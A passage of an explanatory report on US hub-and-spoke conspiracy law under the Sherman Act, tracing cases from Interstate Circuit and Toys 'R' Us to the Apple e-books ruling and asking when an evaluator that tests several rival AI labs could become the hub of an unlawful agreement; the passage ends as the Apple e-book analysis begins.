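# Third-party evaluators that test rival AI labs, and the law on hub-and-spoke conspiracies

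## Agreements through a middleman, and why AI evaluators raise the question

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test an AI company's models, or review its safety claims, from outside the company. There are few of them, and some serve several competing companies at once. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI side by side. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. Each company would presumably like to know these things about the other three.

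Under US antitrust law, a supplier, distributor or service company that deals separately with several rivals can become the centre of an unlawful agreement among them, even if the rivals never speak to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Courts have developed the doctrine since the Supreme Court decided *Interstate Circuit v. United States* in 1939, mostly in disputes over ordinary goods such as films, toys and e-books. An evaluator does not break antitrust law merely by knowing four rivals' secrets. Whether it becomes a hub depends on what it arranges among the companies or passes between them.

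### What evaluators do, and who pays them

A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) typically gives an evaluator remote access to a model before release. The evaluator then checks, for example, whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. It reports to the lab and often publishes part of what it found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes the field as of December 2025, reports that most evaluators got only the access an ordinary user gets. They worked under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw.

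Since then, a few evaluators have become embedded, meaning that their staff work inside a lab with access close to that of employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that these staff will learn things nobody meant to show them. They may overhear a conversation, or see a system unrelated to their review.

Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR relies on donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model access from them. Labs hire Irregular, a for-profit security company, to test their models for dangerous hacking skills. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would lead evaluations from inside the lab, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected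 to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the service, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Governments also run evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In a few pilots, labs have let government institutes see material that most private testers do not get, such as a model's written reasoning and internal documents.

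The lab decides which evaluators get access, whoever pays for the evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the lab controls the terms both when it invites an evaluator and when it hires one. An evaluator therefore needs the goodwill of every lab it hopes to test, which gives it a strong reason to keep each lab's secrets but could also give it a reason to do a favour for a lab that wants one.

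Rival labs will probably share evaluators more often. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do the deeper kind of review. If all the labs must choose from the same few organisations, most of those organisations will end up knowing several labs well.

Much of what evaluators know is competitively sensitive, meaning that it isn't public and would help a rival predict or match a firm's decisions. Release dates and capability results are obvious examples, but less obvious information also counts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) puts evaluation timelines in its most restricted tier, along with which developer METR is working with. A lab that heard a rival's model had just gone to evaluators could make a fair guess at the launch date.

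### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

The most relevant statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, Section 1 would forbid most business, since every contract limits what somebody can do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which restrains trade in some sense but may do so reasonably.

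A contract, a combination and a conspiracy all take at least two parties, so a firm that decides alone to raise its price, cut its output or delay a product does not violate Section 1. (Section 2 of the Act covers conduct by a single firm, but it concerns monopolies and attempts to create them.) A September 2026 lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google relies on this distinction between acting alone and agreeing with others. The plaintiffs pay for the companies' chatbots, and as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they object to an alleged agreement to slow down together, but not to any one company choosing to slow its own progress.

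Parallel conduct, where firms do the same thing at the same time, is lawful on its own. Suppose one lab postpones a model, and its rivals, now under less pressure to release, postpone theirs. Each has made its own decision based on public facts, and a court could hardly order a company to ignore what its competitors do in public. A plaintiff needs either direct evidence of an agreement or "plus factors", which are facts beyond similar behaviour that let a court infer an agreement. The standard example is an act that would hurt the firm unless its rivals did the same.

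Once there is an agreement, a court can judge it in two ways. Under the per se rule, the agreement is illegal without proof that it harmed anyone, and the defendants may not argue that it had benefits. This rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets among competitors. Nearly everything else comes under the rule of reason, where a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this as a fact-specific inquiry into the defendant's market power and the agreement's effects on competition. The inquiry takes years and requires expert economists, and plaintiffs often lose. Much antitrust litigation is about which rule applies.

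In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers labs that agree to pause certain models when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Such a pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but it also limits output, and courts regard agreements among competitors to limit output as a classic restraint of trade. The labs could defend the pause by pointing to the danger it averted if a court applied the rule of reason, but not if it applied the per se rule.

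### The hub, the spokes and the rim

Antitrust law distinguishes horizontal agreements, which are between competitors such as two toy makers, from vertical agreements, which are between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a toy maker and a toy shop. Courts treat vertical agreements much more leniently because they often have an ordinary commercial purpose. A hub-and-spoke conspiracy combines the two. The hub is the firm in the middle, the spokes are the rivals that deal with it, and the rim is the agreement among the rivals. In AI evaluation, the hub would be an evaluator such as METR or Accenture, and the spokes would be the labs. Each lab would have an evaluation contract with the evaluator, but there might be no agreement among the labs.

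A hub-and-spoke case depends on that last link. The wheel metaphor comes from *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a loan fraud prosecution in which the Supreme Court found a hub and spokes but no rim, and so no single conspiracy. The US government explained the antitrust version in a note for the OECD's *Hub-and-spoke arrangements* (2019). According to the note, vertical relationships and the parallel conduct that results from them cannot alone establish a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The competitors must have agreed among themselves, though it does not matter whether the idea was theirs or the hub's.

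A shop's profit from signing a supplier's contract can depend heavily on whether its rivals sign too. Suppose a manufacturer supplies bicycles at $350 each to three shops in one town, which have been selling them for $430. The manufacturer now offers every shop the same contract, which requires it to charge at least $500 or lose the brand. If only one shop signs and the other two undercut it with other brands, it will sell 30 bicycles a year and earn $4,500. If all three sign, each will sell 80 and earn $12,000.

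Suppose instead that the brand is hard to replace, and a shop without it would earn only $2,000 from other makes. Each owner then does better by signing, whatever the others do, because even the bad outcome of $4,500 beats $2,000. The owners each work this out and sign separately, so there is no rim, even though prices rise by $70 and all three shops charge the same. A court would assess each contract on its own as a vertical agreement under the rule of reason, and might well uphold it, for instance because the higher margin pays for mechanics.

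Now assume that other makes are nearly as good, and a shop without the brand would earn $6,000. Signing alone would cost an owner $1,500 a year, so all three refuse. The manufacturer's salesman then returns to each owner and says that the other two will sign if she does. Whenever one agrees, he tells the next, and eventually all three sign. The contracts are worded exactly as before, and the owners still have not spoken to each other. But each has joined a common plan to raise prices, knowing that her competitors were joining and relying on their doing so. This agreement among the shops is the rim, and the three shops and the manufacturer may now all be members of a cartel, which is illegal per se.

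The profit figures are evidence in such a case, but they are not the offence. An owner might have signed at a loss as a gamble, without assurance from anyone. The inference of an agreement is strong when the contract pays only if rivals sign too and a go-between told each owner what the rivals would do. The US note to the OECD lists both as plus factors, along with abrupt changes in business practice and direct communication among the spokes.

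Plaintiffs often have little evidence beyond the contracts. In *Dickson v. Microsoft* (2002), the plaintiffs argued that Microsoft had conspired with three computer makers, citing the makers' similar licensing agreements. A federal appeals court saw no agreement among the makers themselves, which would have formed the "rim" of the wheel, and refused to recognise a hub-and-spoke conspiracy without one. Klein (2020), in *Inferring Agreement in Hub-And-Spoke Conspiracies*, calls the rim requirement well established and notes that courts often reject claims for lack of a rim. By the same reasoning, labs do not agree with each other merely by signing near-identical contracts with one evaluator.

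### Organising an agreement and passing information

The bicycle salesman organised an agreement by collecting commitments from competitors and making each depend on the rest. An evaluator would do the same if it told each lab that the others would hold back their next model provided that lab did too. It would not matter much that the evaluator sold nothing and wanted only safety. If a court classed the result as a naked restriction of output, the per se rule would apply.

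A hub can also create a problem without asking anyone to commit to anything. Suppose the manufacturer ends the contract and instead emails each shop every Monday with the prices the other two plan to charge. An owner who was considering a spring sale sees that her rivals plan none, and drops the idea. Nobody promised a price, but competition has weakened. This is information exchange, the sharing of business data among competitors, either directly or through a third party. Section 1 still requires an agreement, but here it is an agreement to share information, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason. Similarly, a lab might learn from a shared evaluator that its closest rival's next model is months away, and take more time over its own.

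Organising a cartel and exchanging information unlawfully can overlap, since a hub usually organises by passing messages, but they require different proof. To show that an evaluator organised a cartel, a plaintiff must prove that the labs agreed on what they would do, whereas an unlawful exchange requires proof that they agreed to let the information flow and that the exchange harmed competition. An evaluator's employee who reveals a release date at a party has probably broken a contract, but a single leak that no lab asked for or acted on is far from enough to prove either claim.

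Labs already use confidentiality clauses to prevent disclosures they do not want. But antitrust law protects customers, who have most to fear from exchanges of information that every lab would welcome. If a lab consents to a disclosure, the disclosure does not breach its confidentiality agreement, but it can still violate Section 1.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act and can bring civil or criminal cases. It reserves criminal prosecution for naked restraints, such as agreements to fix prices, rig bids, lower output or divide up customers. A company faces fines of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million and ten years in prison. Courts can raise the maximum fine to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss, if either is over $100 million. The FTC brings civil cases under its own statute, which forbids "unfair methods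 of competition", a phrase that covers every violation of the Sherman Act and some other conduct. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of consumers in their states, and most states have their own antitrust laws.

Anyone injured by a violation can also sue for treble damages (three times the actual loss), legal fees and a court order against further violations. In the bicycle town, 240 buyers a year each paid $70 too much, so they lost $16,800 in a year and could claim $50,400. According to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, the threat of such suits often deters companies far more than the threat of criminal sanctions does.

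Liability is also joint and several, so each member of the conspiracy owes the whole sum and the plaintiffs may collect it from any member. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a defendant who pays has no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. If the three shops went bankrupt, the manufacturer would have to pay the full $50,400, even though the shops received the extra $70 per bicycle.

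An evaluator found to be a hub would be in the manufacturer's position, with much more money at stake. The damages would depend on what the labs' customers lost, and the evaluator's income would not limit them. A nonprofit funded by donations could in principle owe three times the overcharge on several companies' AI subscriptions. Felstead explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help an evaluator that had brokered a pause.

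## Interstate Circuit and Toys "R" Us, 1939 to 2000

In the 1930s, R. J. O'Donnell managed two chains of cinemas in Texas and New Mexico. He wanted eight competing film distributors to change their terms, and he let each one know by post that he had asked the other seven, much as the bicycle salesman did in person. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired with him and with each other, although no witness had testified to any agreement among the distributors. Plaintiffs still cite the case when they lack direct evidence of a rim.

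### The letter of July 1934

Interstate Circuit, one of O'Donnell's chains, ran all but one of the first-run cinemas (the first in their area to show a film) in six Texas cities. Its sister chain, Texas Consolidated, had 66 cinemas in other towns. The eight distributors supplied about 75% of the first-class feature films shown in the United States, and they depended heavily on Interstate. In the 1934–35 season, Interstate paid them nearly $1.08 million of the roughly $1.45 million in licence fees they received from cinemas in its six cities.

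Interstate charged at least 40 cents for the better evening seats in most of its first-run cinemas. Independent cinemas showed the same films later, mostly for 15 cents or less and often as double features, which gave filmgoers a good reason to wait.

On 11 July 1934, O'Donnell sent the same letter to the distributors' eight branch managers in Texas, and every copy listed all eight as addressees. He demanded that no cinema later charge less than 25 cents for an evening showing of any film that Interstate had shown for 40 cents or more, and that no cinema ever show such a film as half of a double feature. If a distributor refused, Interstate would not take that distributor's films for its best cinemas at top prices. O'Donnell also asked for a 25-cent minimum in the Rio Grande Valley, where Consolidated operated.

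The branch managers had no authority to agree to this, so they passed the letter to their head offices. O'Donnell and the chains' president then met senior officials from each distributor. All the distributors accepted both demands for Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio, except that one did not apply them in Houston, where it licensed no films to later-run cinemas. They did not accept the demands for Austin or Galveston, and all refused the request for the Rio Grande Valley.

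Independent cinemas in the four cities had to raise their prices by 25% to 150% or go without the most popular films. Some raised their prices, while others refused and lost the films. The trial court found that poorer customers of those that refused could no longer see the industry's best pictures.

### How the Court inferred an agreement

The distributors said each had simply accepted an offer from a valuable customer. The Court rejected this explanation, relying on several facts that would have proved little separately.

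Each branch manager could read the other seven names on the address list, so every distributor knew from the start that its rivals were considering the same demands. Each also knew the risk of acting alone. If one distributor imposed the 25-cent minimum in Dallas and the others did not, the independents could show the others' films at 15 cents, and the first distributor would lose business and goodwill. If all eight imposed it, the independents would have no other distributor to switch to, and the distributors could expect higher profits.

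The demands also differed sharply from past practice. Distributors had usually set a minimum price of 10 or 15 cents, and only three had restricted double features. At least three local managers advised against accepting them, and the independents organised a protest, which failed.

The Court gave most attention to the pattern of the replies. O'Donnell had made one broad proposal, and each distributor could have accepted either demand in any city. Eight firms deciding separately would probably have given different answers. Instead, all eight accepted both restrictions in the same four cities and rejected the demands for the Valley. Galveston's omission made sense because Interstate had no later-run competitors there, but the Court found no such explanation for Austin's. It said it "taxes credulity" to believe that the firms had made such large changes without some understanding that all would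 join.

Finally, the distributors' local managers testified that they had acted independently, but these managers had not made the decision. The distributors called none of the senior officials who had negotiated with O'Donnell, and the Court inferred that those officials' testimony would have hurt the distributors.

The Court upheld the finding that the distributors had agreed among themselves, but added that the government did not need to prove such an agreement. It was enough that the distributors knew joint action was "contemplated and invited" and then went along with the plan. Under this alternative holding, a distributor could join the conspiracy without contacting the others or waiting for their replies before it signed. Each distributor knew that O'Donnell had invited all of them and that the plan would work only if they cooperated, and each joined. The Court also thought that each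 had soon learned that the others had joined, and pointed out that they kept the arrangement going for two more seasons.

Three justices dissented. Justice Roberts argued that a distributor who knew its rivals had accepted the terms, or would accept them, had learned only what it must match to keep Interstate's business. The objection is serious because Interstate paid about three-quarters of the fees in its cities. A distributor might well have given in to such a customer even if it expected the other seven to refuse, like the bicycle shop that cannot do without the brand. But the distributors' replies about the other places count against Roberts. Interstate had the same hold over first-run films in Austin as in Dallas. Consolidated paid over 90% of the fees in its own cities, and the distributors still refused its demand for the Valley. If they had been yielding to a powerful customer,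 they would probably have yielded there as well.

The alternative holding is harder to defend if a court reads it literally. A firm that announces a price increase often hopes its competitors will follow, and they know it. If they do follow, each has joined a plan that works only with general cooperation, yet courts do not treat this as a conspiracy. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the Federal Trade Commission's 1998 decision against Toys "R" Us, Pitofsky agreed with the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda that the Court's language should not be given its broadest meaning, but he thought the Court had reached the right result. In his reading, the distributors were liable because they had accepted a common invitation to do something complicated and costly that made sense only if the others did it too.

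The Supreme Court also held that each distributor's separate contract with Interstate was illegal even without an agreement among the distributors, because it suppressed competition from Interstate's rivals. A middleman can therefore lose a case over its vertical contracts even if the plaintiff fails to prove a rim.

### Separate deals with one broker

The standard example of a wheel without a rim is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown, the president of a lumber company, arranged home-improvement loans that a federal agency would insure. He took a 5% commission and knew that the borrowers would not spend the money on their homes. One borrower, Lekacos, used his loan to open a law office. Two others were partners in a cigarette and pinball machine business.

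Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, and the jury convicted seven of those who stood trial. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government admitted that it had proved at least eight separate conspiracies. Brown was the only connection between the groups. The appeals court had compared them to thieves who sell their loot to the same fence, which does not make the thieves partners even if each knows that the man is a fence.

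The trial judge had told the jury that there was one conspiracy and that the acts and statements of any member could count against all the others. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. In its view, the judge had confused the common purpose of one enterprise with the similar purposes of many separate ones. The borrowers all wanted to deceive lenders, and all used the same method and went through Brown. But whether Brown found a loan for a borrower in one group made no difference to the borrowers in another. The film distributors, by contrast, stood to lose a great deal if their rivals stayed out of the plan.

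A year later, in *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court found a single conspiracy among people who did not all know each other. The defendants had sold a batch of whiskey above the legal maximum price while making the sales look lawful. The salesmen did not know who owned the whiskey, and each sold only part of it. But each knew that the batch was larger than his part and that his sales helped to dispose of it. The Court distinguished *Kotteakos* on these facts. Under *Blumenthal*, conspirators can be strangers if they know that they are contributing to one plan.

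Both were criminal cases, and neither concerned a cartel, but antitrust courts have borrowed the distinction. It can also change how much a firm owes. Because conspirators are jointly and severally liable, a firm inside the rim may owe damages for its competitors' sales as well as its own, while a firm in a case without a rim is liable only for its own contract.

### Stricter standards of proof

*Interstate Circuit* gave courts wide freedom to infer an agreement, which the Supreme Court later narrowed. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had each refused to supply new releases to a suburban cinema in Baltimore, and the Court held that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a herbicide maker had dropped a discount dealer after other dealers complained, and the Court required evidence tending to exclude the possibility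 that the firms had acted independently. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Court applied that test to an alleged conspiracy among competitors and required stronger evidence where the alleged plan made little economic sense. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that judges should dismiss a complaint that lacks facts making an agreement plausible, before the plaintiff can demand the defendants' documents.

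These standards are demanding, but a plaintiff does not have to rule out every innocent explanation. Judge Diane Wood wrote in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000) that requiring 100% certainty would be absurd. The evidence must allow a finding that the firms more likely than not acted together.

*Twombly* probably makes the most difference to a hub-and-spoke claim, because the best evidence is usually in the middleman's files and its staff's memories. The FTC can demand documents before it brings a case, as it did when it investigated Toys "R" Us. A customer who suspects a conspiracy cannot, and must find enough public information to survive a motion to dismiss.

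### Toys "R" Us and the warehouse clubs

The FTC brought its case against Toys "R" Us, which had once been the low-price newcomer itself. By the early 1990s, it sold about 20% of all toys in the United States. It estimated its share at between 35% and 49% in 18 metropolitan areas, including New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and at least 50% in eight other cities. It bought about 30% of the output of the large traditional toy makers and was usually their biggest customer. Hasbro, one of the two largest makers, did not think other shops could replace it.

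Warehouse clubs such as Costco and Pace threatened Toys "R" Us's reputation for low prices. They charged members about $30 a year and sold goods from pallets in large, plain buildings. The first club opened in 1976, and there were about 600 by 1992. Toys "R" Us typically sold toys for 30% more than it paid, while Costco added about 9%. Toys "R" Us staff checked the clubs' shelves and found between 120 and 240 items that their company also sold, at prices up to 30% lower, a difference its president called "embarrassing".

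Toys "R" Us cut some of its prices, but it also tried to change what the clubs could buy. In January 1992, Roger Goddu, its head of merchandising, drew up a policy for its suppliers, and he presented it to them around the time of the industry's annual Toy Fair that February. Under the version that emerged from long negotiations, makers could sell the clubs only special items or combination packs that no other shop carried. Goddu explained the purpose with the example of a Barbie doll that cost $9.99 everywhere else. If a club could sell it only in a set with two smaller dolls, for $14.99 or $16.99, a customer could not easily tell which shop was cheaper.

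A retailer may lawfully announce such a policy. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a firm can state its terms and refuse to deal with anyone who does not meet them. Toys "R" Us went further by asking each maker for an answer, bargaining with those who hesitated, and inspecting many of the special packs before the clubs saw them. Pitofsky found that the company had made vertical agreements with at least ten makers.

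### The makers' reluctance and the retailer's assurances

The makers did not want the policy. Mattel's sales to the clubs had grown by 87% between 1989 and 1991, while its total sales were growing by about 10%. Two other national toy chains had recently gone bankrupt, so the makers were becoming more dependent on Toys "R" Us, and selling to the clubs could reduce that dependence. Mattel's chief executive, John Amerman, had told his staff in 1990 to pursue the clubs more aggressively for this reason. In 1993 an employee of VTech, a smaller maker, wrote a memo setting a goal of regaining club sales to depend less on Toys "R" Us.

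The makers worried most that they would give up the clubs and their competitors would not. Fisher Price told Toys "R" Us that it could not ignore the clubs if its competitors were selling there, and Hasbro said that it could not "sit by idly". Goddu found this frustrating. He testified that the makers always talked about their competition and would not decide on their own.

So Toys "R" Us gave the manufacturers the reassurance they wanted. In October 1991, Amerman told the retailer's chairman, Charles Lazarus, that Mattel would not sell the clubs the same items that it sold to Toys "R" Us. A Mattel memo recorded that this promise was "based on the fact that competition would do the same". Toys "R" Us then used the promise to persuade other manufacturers. A Hasbro executive testified that, around the time of the 1992 Toy Fair, his supervisor returned from a meeting and said that Mattel, Fisher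 Price and other competitors had agreed to keep promoted toys out of the clubs, so Hasbro would do the same. The supervisor doubted that the agreement would last, and said that Hasbro could sell promoted toys to the clubs once a competitor did.

Little Tikes, which made large plastic toys, cared mainly about its closest rival, Today's Kids. When its sales chief asked whether Today's Kids was selling to the clubs, Goddu replied that Today's Kids would be getting out of that business. Goddu had similar conversations with Mattel and Hasbro about each other. Each told him it sold to the clubs only because the other did. He agreed that the message he carried between makers was, in effect, "I'll stop if they stop".

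Pitofsky called this "shuttle diplomacy". If the makers had met in a room and promised each other to cut off the clubs, that would plainly have been an agreement, and he thought they had achieved the same thing through Goddu. Some makers also talked directly. For example, the chief executives of Hasbro and Tyco discussed their club policies in 1992. The FTC did not think any of these conversations alone proved an agreement, but its finding did not depend on them.

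The FTC found that ten toy makers had vertical agreements with Toys "R" Us to restrict their sales to the clubs, but it placed only seven of them in the horizontal agreement that formed the rim: Mattel, Hasbro, Fisher Price, Tyco, Little Tikes, Today's Kids and Tiger Electronics. It had evidence that these seven had wanted assurances about their rivals and had acted on the assurances they received. Sega, VTech and the crayon maker Binney & Smith had accepted much the same restrictions, but the FTC did not find that they had agreed with the other makers.

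### Policing the boycott

Each maker could still gain by cheating, since the clubs would buy ordinary toys from anyone who supplied them. Toys "R" Us sent staff to check the clubs' shelves, and the makers checked on each other. Michael Goldstein, a top Toys "R" Us executive, testified that he got phone calls "all the time" from Mattel about Hasbro's or Fisher Price's toys in the clubs. Goddu would thank the callers and promise to follow up.

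On 17 July 1992, Lazarus met Amerman and passed on complaints from Hasbro and other competitors that Mattel was supplying the clubs. Amerman assured him that Mattel was not shipping its main products to them. Afterwards Mattel stopped filling orders it had already accepted from the clubs. Lazarus met Hasbro's chief executive later on 17 July. Toys "R" Us then received confidential Hasbro memos about what Mattel and others were selling to the clubs. Goddu sent the information to colleagues, some of whom met Mattel that day to review its plans.

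The retailer could also punish a maker. When Pace obtained Mattel's ordinary air hockey game, Toys "R" Us cut its price by almost 20% to match and held back more than $540,000 that it owed Mattel. The two companies settled by splitting the cost of the price cut. After Fisher Price complained about Playskool, a division of Hasbro, Toys "R" Us summoned Playskool's sales chief to its head office. He later said the retailer had taken him "to the shed", and Playskool's compliance improved.

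### What happened to the clubs' toy sales

The makers' sales to the clubs fell steeply. The figures below come from Pitofsky's opinion, and the clubs' share of the market also appears in Wood's.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clubs' share of all US toy sales | 1.9% (1992) | 1.4% (1995) |
| Mattel's sales to all clubs | over $23 million (1991) | $7.5 million (1993) |
| Hasbro's sales to clubs | $9.5 million (1991) | $3.2 million (1993) |
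| Fisher Price's sales to Price Club | about $6 million (late 1980s) | about $220,000 (1993) |
| Tiger Electronics' sales to clubs | $3.5 million (1993) | under $32,000 (after it adopted the policy in 1994) |

The clubs' share of the market had been rising, from 1.5% in 1991, before it fell. Growth in their total sales also slowed, from 22.8% in 1992 to 3.9% in 1994, which may account for some of the lost share. But it cannot explain the fall in Costco's toy sales. Between 1991 and 1993, those sales grew by 51%, about twice as fast as Costco's total sales. Once the boycott took hold, they fell by 1.6% while total sales grew by 19.5%. In 1989, more than 90% of the Mattel toys that the clubs bought were ordinary items that shoppers could compare with those in other shops, but by 1993 none were.

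The cost to shoppers is less certain. An economist for the FTC's lawyers calculated that Toys "R" Us customers would have saved $55 million a year if the company had cut its margin on its 500 best-selling products to match Costco's. Pitofsky accepted that the company would probably have cut prices on fewer products, which would have saved customers less.

### The retailer's defence and the appeal

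Toys "R" Us argued that every maker had a sufficient reason to comply on its own. It said that no sensible company would risk 30% of its sales to keep a small customer, and that a maker might even be pleased if its rivals defied the policy, since that would free shelf space for its own toys. Justice Roberts had made a similar argument for the film distributors. The FTC answered it with testimony, much of it from the retailer's own executives, that the makers would not comply unless their rivals did too. The policy also contradicted plans the makers had written before Goddu approached them. The makers' reluctance did not excuse them, because a firm that gives in to pressure has still agreed.

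The retailer also accused the clubs of free riding, or profiting from services that Toys "R" Us paid for, such as advertising and keeping a full range in stock. Preventing free riding can justify a vertical restriction, but the toy makers were paying for those services. In 1994, Toys "R" Us spent $199 million on advertising and recovered all but $750,000 of it from them. No document from when it was developing the policy mentions free riding.

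The FTC held the boycott illegal both per se and under the rule of reason. One commissioner, Orson Swindle, agreed that the vertical agreements were unlawful but thought there was too little evidence of a horizontal one. On appeal, Wood acknowledged that some of the evidence supported the retailer's account and that reasonable people could differ. Her court only had to decide whether the evidence permitted the FTC's account, and it found that it did. She thought the case for an agreement was stronger than in *Interstate Circuit* because this time there was direct evidence of what the middleman had told each side. A federal appeals court later relied on both cases when it ruled against Apple over e-books.

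Part of the FTC's order, which Wood upheld, barred Toys "R" Us from asking its suppliers about their shipments to discounters. It also barred the company from arranging understandings among suppliers, including by passing on one supplier's complaints, intentions or plans to another. Retailers normally have good reasons to talk to their suppliers, and Toys "R" Us objected that this was a gag order. Wood replied that the company didn't need its suppliers' records of sales to its competitors, and that the FTC may restrict a firm that has broken the law more tightly than the law restricts everyone else.

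### From invitation to monitoring

O'Donnell and Goddu each began with an invitation. This is often lawful, since a powerful customer may present the same terms to all its suppliers, and they will usually guess that it has done so. Pitofsky wrote that an agreement would have been harder to infer if Toys "R" Us had merely told each maker that it was also complaining to the others. The distributors learned little more than that from O'Donnell's address list, so the inference of an agreement in *Interstate Circuit* depended heavily on how they responded.

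The next step was conditional acceptance, in which a supplier would agree only if its competitors did. The toy makers openly stated this condition. No one testified that the film distributors had stated it, so the Court had to infer it from the losses each distributor would have risked by acting alone.

A condition of this kind works only if someone confirms that it has been met, so the middleman then has to give that assurance. The Supreme Court had described this step in *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), which Pitofsky cited against Toys "R" Us. A drug company wanted pharmacies to stop advertising discounts. It approached one chain, Dart Drug, used Dart's willingness to win over the others, and then told Dart that they had agreed. O'Donnell's assurances are harder to trace because the officials who met him never testified, but the Court was satisfied that each distributor soon knew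 that the others had joined. A middleman can give such assurances without trading goods or having market power, so an organisation that only tests its clients' products, such as an AI evaluator, could do it too. But O'Donnell and Goddu could also threaten to stop buying, which gave their suppliers a strong reason to listen.

The last step was monitoring, which discourages members from cheating on an agreement and can also be evidence that the agreement exists. In *United States v. General Motors* (1966), car dealers hired shoppers to find out which dealers were still supplying discounters, and General Motors used the results to get those dealers to stop. The Supreme Court counted this joint policing as part of the conspiracy. The complaints that toy makers sent to Goddu are more ambiguous on their own, because a maker might report a rival simply to win favour with a big customer. Together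 with the earlier promises, they suggest that each maker regarded its rivals' compliance as part of the bargain. A plaintiff can win without evidence of monitoring. The opinion in *Interstate Circuit* mentions no policing by O'Donnell, who perhaps had little need of it, since anyone could see what a cinema charged and whether it was showing two films.

Simon Brown, the loan broker, also dealt with many people who wanted the same thing. But his borrowers never made their applications depend on anyone else's, so he had no assurances to pass between the groups and no common promise to enforce.

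## The Apple e-books and musical instruments rulings, 2009 to 2015

Over three days in January 2010, five of the six largest US book publishers signed near-identical contracts with Apple. Each contract was vertical and would normally have been lawful. But Apple had told each publisher what the others were doing, much as Goddu had told the toy makers. In *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al.* (2013), Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Apple had helped the publishers fix prices. In *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld her ruling. Eight weeks later, another appeals court rejected a hub-and-spoke claim about guitars.

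### Amazon's $9.99 price

Amazon launched its Kindle reader in 2007, and by 2009 it sold nearly 90% of all e-books. It bought them at wholesale and set its own retail prices. It sold many new releases and bestsellers for $9.99, which was roughly what it had paid for them, and sometimes less.

The publishers still received their full wholesale price on these sales, but they worried that readers who got used to $9.99 might stop buying hardcovers, which often cost $30 or more. They also worried that Amazon might demand lower wholesale prices once it was strong enough, or sign up authors directly.

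No publisher thought it could change Amazon's mind alone. A Penguin executive told the company's board that a single publisher would risk retribution, so the industry needed "a common strategy". The publishers' chief executives had dinner together about once a quarter, in private rooms at New York restaurants and without lawyers, and talked freely about Amazon's prices. They later testified that they had seen no reason to hold back because publishers competed for authors and not on price. One Hachette executive was more cautious, and advised a colleague to "double delete" an email in which he had passed on a rival's secret plan to delay the e-book of a Stephen King novel.

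By December 2009, four of the six publishers had begun or announced such delays, hoping to protect hardcovers and put pressure on Amazon. But Penguin found that a delayed e-book never recovered its lost sales, and John Sargent, the head of Macmillan, called the practice "entirely stupid" even as his company prepared to adopt it. When Apple arrived, the publishers were already coordinating but had not found a method that worked.

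### Apple's contracts

Apple planned to unveil the iPad on 27 January 2010 and wanted to announce an e-book shop with it. Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's online stores, met all six publishers on 15 and 16 December 2009. He did not want to lose money by matching Amazon's price, and he suggested prices of up to $14.99, which delighted the publishers.

Hachette and HarperCollins proposed an agency model, in which the publisher sets the retail price and the shop sells the book as its agent for a commission. Cue first rejected the idea and then adopted it, with a 30% commission for Apple. He expected the publishers to set prices as high as he would let them, so he added price caps, set at $12.99 or $14.99 for most new releases and bestsellers. Both sides understood that the caps would become the actual prices.

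Few people would buy a book from Apple for $12.99 while Amazon charged $9.99 for it. Apple therefore first asked the publishers, in emails of 4 and 5 January, to move every other retailer to the agency model too. A week later it sent out draft contracts that replaced this demand with a most-favoured-nation clause.

A most-favoured-nation clause requires one party to give the other terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. Buyers often ask for one to make sure no competitor gets a better deal, and Apple had used one before when buying music at wholesale. The e-book clause was unusual because it covered the retail price. If any other shop sold a new release for less, the publisher had to cut its price in Apple's shop to match, even if the other shop had chosen the discount itself.

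### The clause applied to one book

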